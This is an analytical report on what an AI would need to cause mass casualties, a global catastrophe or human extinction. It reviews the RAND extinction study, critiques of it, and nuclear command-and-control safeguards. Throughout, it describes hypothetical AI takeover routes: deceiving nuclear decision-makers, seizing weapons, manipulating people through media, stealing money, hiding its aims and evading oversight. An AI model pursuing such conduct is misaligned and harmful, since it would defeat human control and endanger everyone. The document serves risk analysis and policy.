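# What an AI would need in order to cause a global catastrophe: the practical barriers

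## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what stands between an AI and causing one?

Global catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, acting on their own or in human hands, help cause harm on a worldwide scale. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND. Much of the debate is about whether an AI would ever come to pursue aims that conflict with human interests. A separate question is what an AI, or a person with an AI's help, would have to do in practice to kill people on a worldwide scale, and what would get in their way.

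A barrier here is any external obstacle that an attacker must overcome to cause mass harm, such as a locked door or a colleague who refuses to help. How much protection a barrier gives depends on the outcome in question, and people arguing about AI often switch from one outcome to another without saying so.

### Four outcomes

A mass-casualty event kills thousands of people or more. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or causes the collapse of the systems that sustain it. Extinction is the death of every human. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, and it need not involve any deaths.

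The first three differ in scale much more than their names suggest. In March 1995 the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, released poison in the Tokyo subway. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the toll as 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. Although this is one of the best-known attacks of its kind, its death toll was well short of a mass-casualty event. COVID-19 killed millions, which is a thousand times the threshold for a mass-casualty event but still well under one per cent of the roughly eight billion people alive. The Black Death came closer to a global catastrophe, killing 200 million people by the estimate the paper cites, the equivalent of four billion today.

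Extinction would be even harder to cause. In Vermeer's article, a hypothetical disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attacker who had killed that many people would still have most of the difficulty ahead, because the survivors would tend to be the people who were hardest to reach.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same separation in more general terms. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it deliberately gives no operational detail. They argue that global disruption does not necessarily lead to the collapse of civilisation, nor collapse to extinction. Human populations are dispersed and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some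 additional mechanism to kill everyone who was left. They also emphasise recovery, because two disasters with the same death toll could lead to very different futures if only one spared the knowledge and organisation that survivors need to rebuild.

Loss of control does not belong on this scale. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation goes. They call this permanent disempowerment and count it as an existential outcome, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, even though no disaster has to come before it.

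Some writers think loss of control matters chiefly because of what could follow. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied to Vermeer's team in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI that had taken control could carry out its plans over as long a period as it liked, with people unable to interfere. If that is right, many of the practical difficulties of killing everyone shrink, since most of them come from having to act quickly against people who resist. But the argument assumes that the loss of control is permanent, because a temporary loss would not give an AI unlimited time. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanence as a claim that needs its own evidence.

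Showing that an AI could help to kill ten thousand people does not show that it could cause human extinction, and the smaller catastrophe may still be possible even if extinction is nearly impossible.

### Two cases and five barriers

Harm on this scale could start with misuse, where a person or group pursues a harmful aim with help from AI, or with an autonomous AI that pursues such an aim without a person directing it to. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same distinction between "malicious use" and "rogue AIs", and add two further sources of danger, competitive pressure and organisational accidents, which can contribute to either.

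Misuse and autonomous action call for different remedies. Misuse may begin with a system that does exactly what its user asks, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, so training an AI to follow instructions faithfully does nothing to prevent it. The autonomous case requires a system that behaves in ways its designers did not intend. A person might also combine the two by deliberately releasing an AI with a destructive goal and then ceasing to direct it.

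Five barriers stand in the way, in different proportions in each case.

- Access: an attacker has to reach the weapon, the laboratory or the control system, much as a burglar needs a way into the house.
- Materials and logistics: someone has to obtain physical things, move them and make them work together, and a recipe does not fill a pantry.
- Human cooperation: big jobs take many hands, and each pair belongs to somebody who may refuse, make mistakes or talk.
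- Detection: preparations leave traces, and a neighbour, a bank clerk or an inspector who notices in time can have them stopped.
- The AI's dependence on people: computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and an AI that killed the workers who provide these would be sawing off its own branch.

A human attacker can already act in the physical world, for example by renting a room, carrying a box or signing for a delivery. He usually lacks skill, and AI could help him most there. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other help available. The fifth barrier hardly affects him, since he does not need the AI to keep running after the attack.

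Estimates of how much AI uplift raises the risk of catastrophe can be too high if they ignore the other barriers. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who have both the skills and the access to make one. They conclude that AI assistants could raise the risk by orders of magnitude by giving the skills to orders of magnitude more people. This follows only if lack of access does not hold those people back. Hendrycks and colleagues argue separately that the technology is getting cheaper and easier to obtain, and their conclusion depends on that claim at least as much as on anything about AI.

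An AI acting alone is in nearly the opposite position to a lone human attacker. It may have the skill, but it has no body, so it must find people or machines to act for it and keep them working. Its main obstacles are securing human cooperation and depending on people, which trouble a lone human attacker least. Sienicki and Sienicki accept only part of the common objection that AI has no body, because an AI could also exert influence through software interfaces, organisations and people who act on what it tells them. They add that published experiments with AI tool use show particular abilities under test conditions, but do not establish that an AI could reliably operate critical infrastructure.

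An organisation may also come to depend on an AI so heavily that it cannot do without the system, even though it has the legal authority and the physical means to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki give this as one reason why an off switch may fail in practice. The AI would still need its technicians, but their employers would have a strong reason to keep it running.

### Test scores and effects in the world

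Laboratories measure AI mostly by tests, and the scores have risen quickly. An AI would need more than high scores to cause a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish intelligence from agency and resources. They use intelligence to mean demonstrated ability on specified tasks, such as prediction or planning. Agency concerns how a working system selects actions and carries them out. Resources are whatever the system can use, including computing power, money, tools and help from people.

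The same model has little agency when it answers one question and stops. It has a good deal more when the surrounding software lets it act, look at the result and act again, though nothing inside the model has changed. Resources work similarly: a model that could only describe an operation can perform it once somebody connects it to the right outside service. The authors add two more factors, the authority that an organisation delegates to a system and the coordination of many people and machines, and write the whole as a function:

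*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *P* is effective power, *c* cognitive capability, *a* autonomy, *r* access to resources, *d* delegated authority, *k* coordination, and *η* the institutions and controls around the system. *F* is unspecified and its terms have no scale, so nobody can calculate anything with it. It is useful as a checklist, because it helps readers avoid two mistakes. One is to conclude that a system could kill everyone because it outscores every human expert. The other is to assume that a mediocre system can do little harm. A mediocre system in a critical post, or one on which thousands of organisations rely, may do more damage than a brilliant one unconnected to anything.

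These factors can change, however. Operators widen a system's role over time, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that some systems may obtain more resources for themselves. A sufficiently capable AI might earn money or persuade people to give it access. So intelligence is most clearly separate from the other factors in current systems, and becomes less so as capability grows.

In late 2026, AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out many steps, can complete some research and programming tasks that would take a person several hours, but they fail at many others. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents complete without help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Fortune (2026)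 reported in September that people at the company still set the research priorities and decide which systems to deploy.

These results show a gap between how AI models perform on tests and how they perform in real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people, and on its original chart the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026 it added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of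 task an AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is widening.

Naam is probably right about the level, but the trend is less reassuring than his title implies. By OpenAI's figures, the success rate for the longer assignments was 13 per cent in March and had nearly tripled by October. The agents did all of this work on computers, inside a company that wants them to succeed and pays for them. TechRadar reports OpenAI's estimate that the median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October. An AI secretly pursuing a harmful aim would have to find both the computing power and the goodwill elsewhere.

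### Where barriers fit in ordinary risk analysis

Security analysts had a way of thinking about such problems long before AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), from a think tank that scientists of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, applies it to AI:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat take effect, and consequence covers the harm that results. Vaccination against polio made populations far less vulnerable, and the risk fell steeply although the virus still exists. The NotPetya computer attack illustrates consequence, since the program spread by itself and did its damage far beyond the original target. In nuclear policy, hotlines between governments reduce vulnerability to a misunderstanding, while treaties that cap arsenals limit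 the consequence if one occurs.

Most of the barriers reduce vulnerability. Guarded facilities, people who refuse to help and inspectors who notice suspicious activity all make a society harder to hurt, whatever the attacker intends. Materials and logistics affect both threat and vulnerability, because they depend on what the attacker can manage and on how well others control the supplies. Uplift raises the threat. An AI's dependence on people lowers the threat and may also limit the consequence, since a system that stops when the power fails cannot finish what it started. The four outcomes are different values of the consequence term.

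The Federation of American Scientists warns against reading the formula literally, which would mean that the risk is zero if any factor is zero, so one perfect barrier would be enough. The formula is a heuristic, because attackers adapt to defences and the three terms do not vary independently. AI makes this problem worse. When the attackers are people, weak oversight of an AI is a vulnerability they might exploit. If the AI is powerful enough to escape that oversight and act for itself, the same weakness creates a new threat.

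The barriers can also fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards which share infrastructure, information or a mistaken assumption may all fail at once. A very capable AI would weaken several barriers at the same time. For example, an AI good enough at persuasion to recruit helpers might also be good at hiding why it needed them. Five barriers with a shared weakness could give much less protection than five independent ones.

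## What did the RAND study of AI and human extinction find?

Vermeer's Scientific American article summarises a longer RAND study from May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. About six months earlier, RAND (2024) had assessed AI for the US government alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In the 2025 study, the authors took three of these threats, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and asked whether an AI could use any of them to kill every human being.

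Vermeer's summary is that an AI would find it very hard to cause human extinction, but the study's findings on individual scenarios are more worrying. The team rejected the nuclear scenario, could not reach a conclusion about the disease scenario, and thought the climate scenario might refute their initial hypothesis.

### A hypothesis that one example could refute

The three authors (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

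A claim of this kind is almost impossible to confirm, because three failed scenarios show only that those three fail. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says, a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. One convincing scenario would be enough to refute the claim, but the word "conclusively" sets a high standard. If a scenario might well end in extinction but nobody can show that it would, the hypothesis still stands.

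The team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would want to. They counted only complete extinction, so a scenario that ended in the collapse of civilisation did not qualify.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. His team doubted that such figures help policymakers and analysed scenarios instead. Their findings therefore describe what is possible but not how likely it is.

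Historical evidence is also of little use for estimating the odds. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, which leaves deep uncertainty whatever method a researcher uses.

### Nuclear war

The RAND study considered three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could build AI into its decision-making, an AI could deceive the officials who decide, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

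The main barriers to extinction by nuclear war are physical limits rather than the security around the weapons. Vermeer supposes that an AI could launch all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold. Even then, people live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer concludes that some people would survive and might rebuild.

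This reasoning rests on the limits of what nuclear weapons can do, so it would hold even if nuclear security failed completely. That makes it a strong argument against extinction, but it isn't evidence of how well nuclear security works. It implies that some people would survive, even though any given person could still be killed.

Most of the deaths in a nuclear war might come from hunger. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled the resulting famine in *Nature Food* (2022). Soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out and would dim the sun for years. Temperatures would fall, and harvests and fish catches would shrink. The researchers also assumed that countries would stop trading food. They found that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. In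 the larger war, they estimated that the attacks themselves would kill about 360 million people, so famine would account for more than nine in ten deaths.

Scientists disagree about these numbers, mostly about the first step. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional nuclear war and found that far less soot reached the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed, and that it had little effect on the climate. Robock's group replied that the simulated fire had much less to burn than a dense city would. A US National Academies review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found large uncertainties at every step, from the fires to the effects on food.

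The RAND team's conclusion that humanity would survive a nuclear war holds whichever side of this dispute is right. If the critics are right, the war would kill far fewer people than Xia and colleagues estimate, and extinction is even less likely. If Xia and colleagues are right, about three billion of today's eight billion people would survive. The conclusion is not much comfort, because the death of five billion people is a global catastrophe on any definition, yet under the team's rules it counts as a scenario in which the AI fails.

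Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic. Even if it would not kill everyone, the study gives no support for the claim that AI could not make it much worse. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory reads the full report as treating deception of decision-makers and unauthorised control of weapons as serious risks. On that reading, RAND's researchers set these aside as extinction threats only because they thought one nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone.

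### Disease and the arithmetic of survivors

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer thinks an engineered disease could probably approach 100 per cent lethality and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world, but reaching everyone would be very hard.

Let *N* be the number of people alive, *r* the share of them whom the disease reaches, and *f* the share of those people who die. The number of survivors is then

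*S* = *N* × (1 − *r* × *f*)

If the disease reached all eight billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, 800,000 would survive, which is Vermeer's figure. That is at least a hundred times the few thousand he thinks could revive the species.

| Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 800 million |
| 99 per cent | 80 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,000 |

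Lethality alone is not enough to cause extinction. A disease that killed everyone who caught it but missed one person in a hundred would leave 80 million survivors, a hundred times as many as in Vermeer's example of a less deadly disease. A disease's reach matters as much as its lethality, and people can limit its reach. Vermeer expects communities to isolate themselves once they understand what is happening, and an AI would then have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

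The study treats the disease scenario as a long campaign rather than a single release. After the pandemic, someone or something would have to act again, against people who were now on their guard. According to The Sociable, the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and would not rule it out.

The headcount can also make survival look more likely than it is. A few thousand people in one fertile valley have better prospects than the same number scattered across five continents in groups of ten. The authors concede that a reduced population would be less resilient, so even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction from the next natural catastrophe. A catastrophe that leaves the population above Vermeer's threshold might therefore still lead to extinction, only more slowly.

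The RAND study also accepts that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to be so nearly perfect. Two disasters that each killed 99 per cent of people would together leave 800,000 alive, the same as one that killed 99.99 per cent, but only if the second also killed 99 per cent of the first's survivors. It might kill a smaller share, because many of them would have survived by living somewhere remote or shutting themselves away early, which might protect them again. It might also kill a larger share, because the survivors might already be hungry and have no hospitals. Which effect would be larger depends on the disasters, and the study does not provide a general answer.

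### Deliberate heating of the climate

The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to new places, towards the poles if they had to. They were much more worried about gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI arranged for industry to produce and release enough of them, the planet might have no habitable place left.

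The authors called this scenario a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis". Nobody can isolate a village from the planet's temperature, whereas a nuclear war leaves regions that no warhead hits and a pandemic leaves communities that no infected person visits. In the formula, *r* is therefore 1 from the start.

The scenario is much weaker on the AI's role. According to The Sociable's account, the AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a very large scale and conceal both its purpose and its effects. The authors admit that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in this. Factories employ people, other people handle the shipments, and global warming is hard to hide because temperatures are easy to measure. A determined government could presumably attempt the same thing without AI.

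The climate scenario comes closest to describing something that would kill everyone. Its physics seems the most complete, but it would also give people the most time to notice and respond, while the nuclear scenario involves weapons that already exist and could be used within hours. Whether the climate scenario refutes the hypothesis depends on how much weight one puts on "conclusively", because the team showed that a large enough release of greenhouse gases could end human life but left open whether an AI could cause one.

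### Four requirements

From the three scenarios, the authors derived four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the aim of causing it
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers

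Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail, but does not claim that having them would be enough to succeed. The last three requirements largely overlap with the five barriers. Access and materials fall under the second requirement, and human cooperation and detection fall under the third. The first requirement differs from the barriers because it concerns what the AI is trying to do.

The fourth follows from the need to kill the final survivors. If that takes further action after society has begun to collapse, whatever takes that action must still be running.

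Two of the four requirements, the intent to cause the outcome and the ability to survive it, are unnecessary for a global catastrophe short of extinction. An AI could start a nuclear war that causes billions of people to starve, even if the AI did not survive the war. Such a war could also begin through error or through a deception with a more limited purpose. The study concludes that extinction would not be plausible in any of its scenarios unless an actor deliberately sought it. That conclusion is reasonable for extinction but would be a poor one for the deaths of a billion people. The four requirements are therefore far too strict as a general test of whether AI is dangerous.

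If a person misuses an AI to try to cause human extinction, the person can supply the aim and some of the physical access, so the AI doesn't need to. But the person would be no better than the AI at tracking down the last survivors around the world, and would probably have died well before then.

Developers are also trying to build some of the required capabilities. Vermeer accepts that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers are working on more autonomous systems and have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. Four months after the extinction study, he, Lathrop and two other RAND researchers returned to the second requirement in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). They warn that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or a state that used one. They have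 in mind robots that move freely and handle objects well, directed by an AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can.

That paper concerns the national security of the United States more than human extinction. It says that experts disagree about when such an AI might exist, and that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings. Still, it shows that the second requirement could become easier to meet. An AI with no way to act physically in 2025 could have many more machines available later, because companies had sold them for other purposes.

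### Does the study justify carrying on with AI?

Vermeer also argues that people should not shut down AI development to avoid a catastrophe that is "potential but highly uncertain", even one as grave as extinction. A shutdown would make sense, he says, only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, and they care a great deal.

This is the weakest part of the article. A person can want the benefits of AI and still prefer to wait for them if the danger is large enough and waiting reduces it. Whether the danger is large enough depends on the probability of extinction, which the team chose not to estimate, and uncertainty about a risk is no reason to treat it as small. Vermeer's comparison also leaves out catastrophes short of extinction, which the study excluded but which anyone weighing the harms of AI would have to include.

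His recommendations are better, partly because they do not depend on the verdict. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on gases that heat the planet, closer surveillance for pandemics and investment in AI safety research. Each would help whether the threat came from an AI or from people. The Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach. That is unfair, because he asks for nuclear disarmament and better disease monitoring, but he does ask for little that would restrain AI itself.

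### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Observatory also thinks that the team measured the wrong thing. It argues that those who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about one in every 7,800 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country of nine million then surrendered. Since an AI in control could take its time over extinction, the Observatory concludes that taking control, and so creating a risk of eventual extinction, is much easier than killing everyone directly.

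According to the reply, an AI might not need force, because it could use social and traditional media to manipulate what people believe. It could also steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it could not do itself.

This is a good objection to the study's design, because an analysis of only direct attacks on a free population will miss the possibility that an AI takes control first. The team assumes in its calculations that people will scatter, hide and resist, but a population under an AI's control might do none of these things. Control would also make the fourth requirement easier to meet, since the AI could keep its human maintainers alive until machines could replace them.

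However, Rotterdam does not show that this route would work for an AI. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, and a German army was in the country to accept the surrender and enforce it, so the deaths in the bombing measure only part of what the conquest required. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, which means large numbers of people or machines, and the Observatory does not explain where they would come from, beyond suggesting that an AI could hire them. Taking control requires fewer deaths than extinction does, but it may require much more organisation, since a disease can kill people but can't govern them.

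The occupation of the Netherlands also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany, whereas the Observatory's argument depends on lasting control. If outsiders could reverse an AI's occupation, the AI would be worse off than when it started, because everyone would then know what it was.

The Observatory's other main criticism concerns the choice of scenarios. The RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate, and the Observatory thinks it is hopeless to predict the plans of something much smarter than us. Other routes appear in the literature. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, cites work on "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control over the politics, economy and culture it depends on. That process involves no single attack, so a study of attacks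 would not cover it.

The Observatory is right that three scenarios cannot cover everything an AI might do, but this does not establish that a workable fourth one exists. One reader of the post objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools for killing people, and that the natural first step would be to offer a strategy the RAND team had overlooked. Another asked for a concrete example. The reply to the first objection was that a ruler with lasting control could order part of the population to kill the rest, as has happened in historical genocides. But this method requires an AI that already rules, and it doesn't explain how the AI would come to rule.

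The reply also overstates its case in places. The Observatory quotes the study's main conclusion as "It turns out it is very hard for AI to kill us all" and calls this vastly overconfident. Vermeer's sentence in Scientific American includes the qualification that it is "not completely out of the realm of possibility", and the study's conclusions on disease and climate are even more cautious. The Observatory accepts that the full report is more nuanced than the article, and that its own scenario of manipulation and takeover is speculative. The reply's title says that AI *could* cause human extinction, and the RAND researchers agree on that narrow point, since they could not rule it out.

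## Could an AI gain control of a nuclear weapon?

RAND's case against extinction by nuclear war did not depend on how well states guard their weapons, so it leaves open how hard it would be for an AI to gain control of even one. A government might give an AI the authority to launch. An AI might take that authority by breaking into the systems that carry launch orders. Or it might help somebody build or steal a bomb.

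The stakes are higher with nuclear weapons than in most military uses of AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, thought that cost and production capacity would keep autonomous weapons, such as armed drones that pick their own targets, from causing a global catastrophe in the near term. They thought AI used in, around or against nuclear forces had significantly more potential to cause one. They count a million deaths across several regions as a global catastrophe. A large nuclear war would pass that threshold, and also the much higher one of killing a large share of humanity.

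### From the president to the launch crew

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and communications a state uses to decide on, authorise and carry out the use of nuclear weapons. The American version consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, traced the path of an order through these systems in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), using official documents and interviews with former officials.

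Only the president can order the use of any of the nearly four thousand nuclear weapons in the US stockpile, and he needs nobody's agreement. His advisers may object, but they must then transmit and implement his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear forces. If missiles were on their way, he would have less than ten minutes from the first warning to choose among prepared options.

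Next, the president has to prove his identity to a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, using a code on a card. People often call this "the nuclear codes", but it cannot launch anything. Officers at the centre turn his choice into an encrypted message and broadcast it to the launch crews, who open locked safes, take out sealed codes and compare them with the message to check that it is genuine.

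Several people must then act together. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. On land, five crews of two officers are responsible for each squadron of 50 missiles. When both officers in a crew turn their keys at the same time, that counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse.

These two-person rules protect against a rogue officer but not against a president. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. Letting any one officer block a launch would help prevent unauthorized launches but could also stop an authorized one, so planners built in spare crews. Knight-Boyle still considers the chance of a launch without a presidential order extremely low.

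Officers have some room for judgment when a president gives the order unexpectedly. Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked what was going on and why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. If an attack were already under way, however, they would have little time for questions, and the order would probably look legal.

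To launch American missiles without the president, an AI would have to deceive or replace several groups of people whose procedures exist largely to catch forgeries. No human impostor has overcome the same problem in eighty years.

### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other large arsenals. Under Russian doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that connects them to the command network, and outside experts are unsure whether the president could launch without the other two.

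Russia also has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union built it in the early 1980s because its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could retaliate. The journalist David Hoffman describes how it works in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and got no answer, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

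According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. This is relevant to AI because even these planners, who expected to die and so had an unusually strong reason to automate, wanted a human to take the last step. But they also let a machine determine when those officers would receive launch authority, and the officers would have had almost no information except from the machine. SIPRI (2019), a peace research institute in Stockholm, includes the Dead Hand among the cold war's lessons for automation in nuclear weapons. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. It is not publicly known whether Russia has automated it further since then.

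China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. For decades the country is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Crews would have had to bring the two together before a launch, which takes time and many people. The US Defense Department believes this is changing, and that China is putting missiles in new silos and building the early-warning systems it would need to fire them before an incoming attack landed.

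China's old practice of storing warheads away from their missiles would have been a stronger barrier to an AI than any launch code, because an AI cannot move a warhead to a distant missile by hacking a computer. If the Pentagon is right, China is giving up some of that protection so that it can respond faster, as the United States and Russia did long ago.

### Would a government hand over the decision?

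No government has publicly given an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and four have renounced the idea in some form. The United States was the first, in 2022, when the Biden administration promised in its review of nuclear policy to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year.

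Chris McGuire worked on the policy at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls suggesting in 2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions. He says Defense Department officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because the officials had bigger concerns.

China followed two years later, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, which he counts as a win by the standards of US-China arms control.

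The sentence agreed with China covers less than the 2022 American promise. The American promise applies to actions critical to informing the president as well as to carrying out his orders, so it includes warning systems and staff work. The sentence with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a country could let AI detect an attack, assess the enemy's intentions and draft the response, and still comply as long as a person made that decision.

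Congress has also made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. This is weaker than a prohibition. A 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

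At the United Nations, nuclear-armed states have been the least willing to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than a hundred countries voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

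The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and issued a declaration repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes the declaration as symbolic. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Donald Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

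### How much AI is already in nuclear systems?

Nuclear systems already use AI, but not for anything close to the launch decision. According to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all use AI techniques in their command systems. Most people today would not recognise these techniques as AI, because the term covers decades-old software as well as the large models of the 2020s. Newer deep learning models would bring more problems, and different ones.

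Two accounts from 2026 seem to conflict on how far the newer kind has got. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They said there had been progress in cybersecurity for nuclear networks.

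Both accounts can be true. The commander was talking about analysing large streams of data, and a command can depend on AI for that without using any in the launch chain. Still, much of the evidence comes from what officials choose to disclose, and they have good reasons to emphasise modernisation when they address Congress and caution when they address anyone else.

McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection, and wants to exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. This distinction is reasonable but harder to maintain than it seems. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that nobody has settled what meaningful human control is when leaders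 rely on an AI's assessments, or when AI has made events move too fast for them to do anything else. Whether an AI could exploit that reliance to bring about a strike is a separate question from whether it could launch one itself.

### Pledges without procedures

A promise that a human will decide whether to launch leaves open what that person has to do. For example, no pledge so far specifies whether it is enough for an officer to have thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation to launch. A usable rule would have to set out which tasks software may perform, how much time and independent information a person must have, and who checks that the rule is followed.

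Checking compliance would be difficult even with good will, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't confirm that a program is absent. Vaddi similarly argues that to know whether either side was keeping to the joint statement with China, the other would have to understand how AI fits into its military, which both sides guard closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, finds it unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with the statement. The same month, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards".

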